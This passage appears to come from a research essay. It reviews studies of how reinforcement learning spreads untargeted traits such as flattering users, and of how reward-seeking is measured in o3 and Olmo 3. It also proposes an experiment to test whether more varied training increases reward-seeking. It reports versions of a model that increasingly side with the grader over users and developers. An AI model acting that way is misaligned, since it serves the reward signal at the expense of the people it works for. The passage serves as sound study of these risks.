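Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study a related question, how RL spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. They adapt the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

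ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait, s is a response's score for that trait, and ω is the factor by which an update changes the response's probability. Suppose 20 per cent of responses flatter the user, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other responses by 0.95. The share of flattering responses then rises to 24 per cent, and the covariance is 0.04, equal to the increase. The second term is zero if a given response always has the same score.

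Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for giving the right answer. They measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model, and the equation closely tracked changes in that influence during training. This is good evidence that their estimates work, but it doesn't test a theory of which traits will spread. The equation is true by definition if the update creates no responses that were previously impossible. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the equation describes a change that has already happened.

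To test the prediction about variety, researchers also need a way to measure reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL and didn't find the effect. These results don't settle the prediction, because neither experiment compared training runs that differed only in variety.

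A proper test would train several copies of one model with the same computing power and number of updates, changing only how many kinds of environment they see. The environments would have to be equally difficult and their graders equally easy to exploit. Researchers would also need to measure how common reward-seeking is at the start and how much of it transfers from one environment to another. They would have to check any probe they used at each stage, because training can change how the model represents a trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by freezing the layers they measured, which developers wouldn't normally do in a full training run.

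The prediction would gain strong support if reward-seeking increased with the variety of training by roughly the amount those measurements implied, in more than one family of models. It would be in doubt if reward-seeking was present at the start and transferred well, but became no more common as training became more varied. If reward-seeking hardly transferred at all, finding no increase would not count against the derivation, but it would mean that the derivation's warning did not apply to that model.
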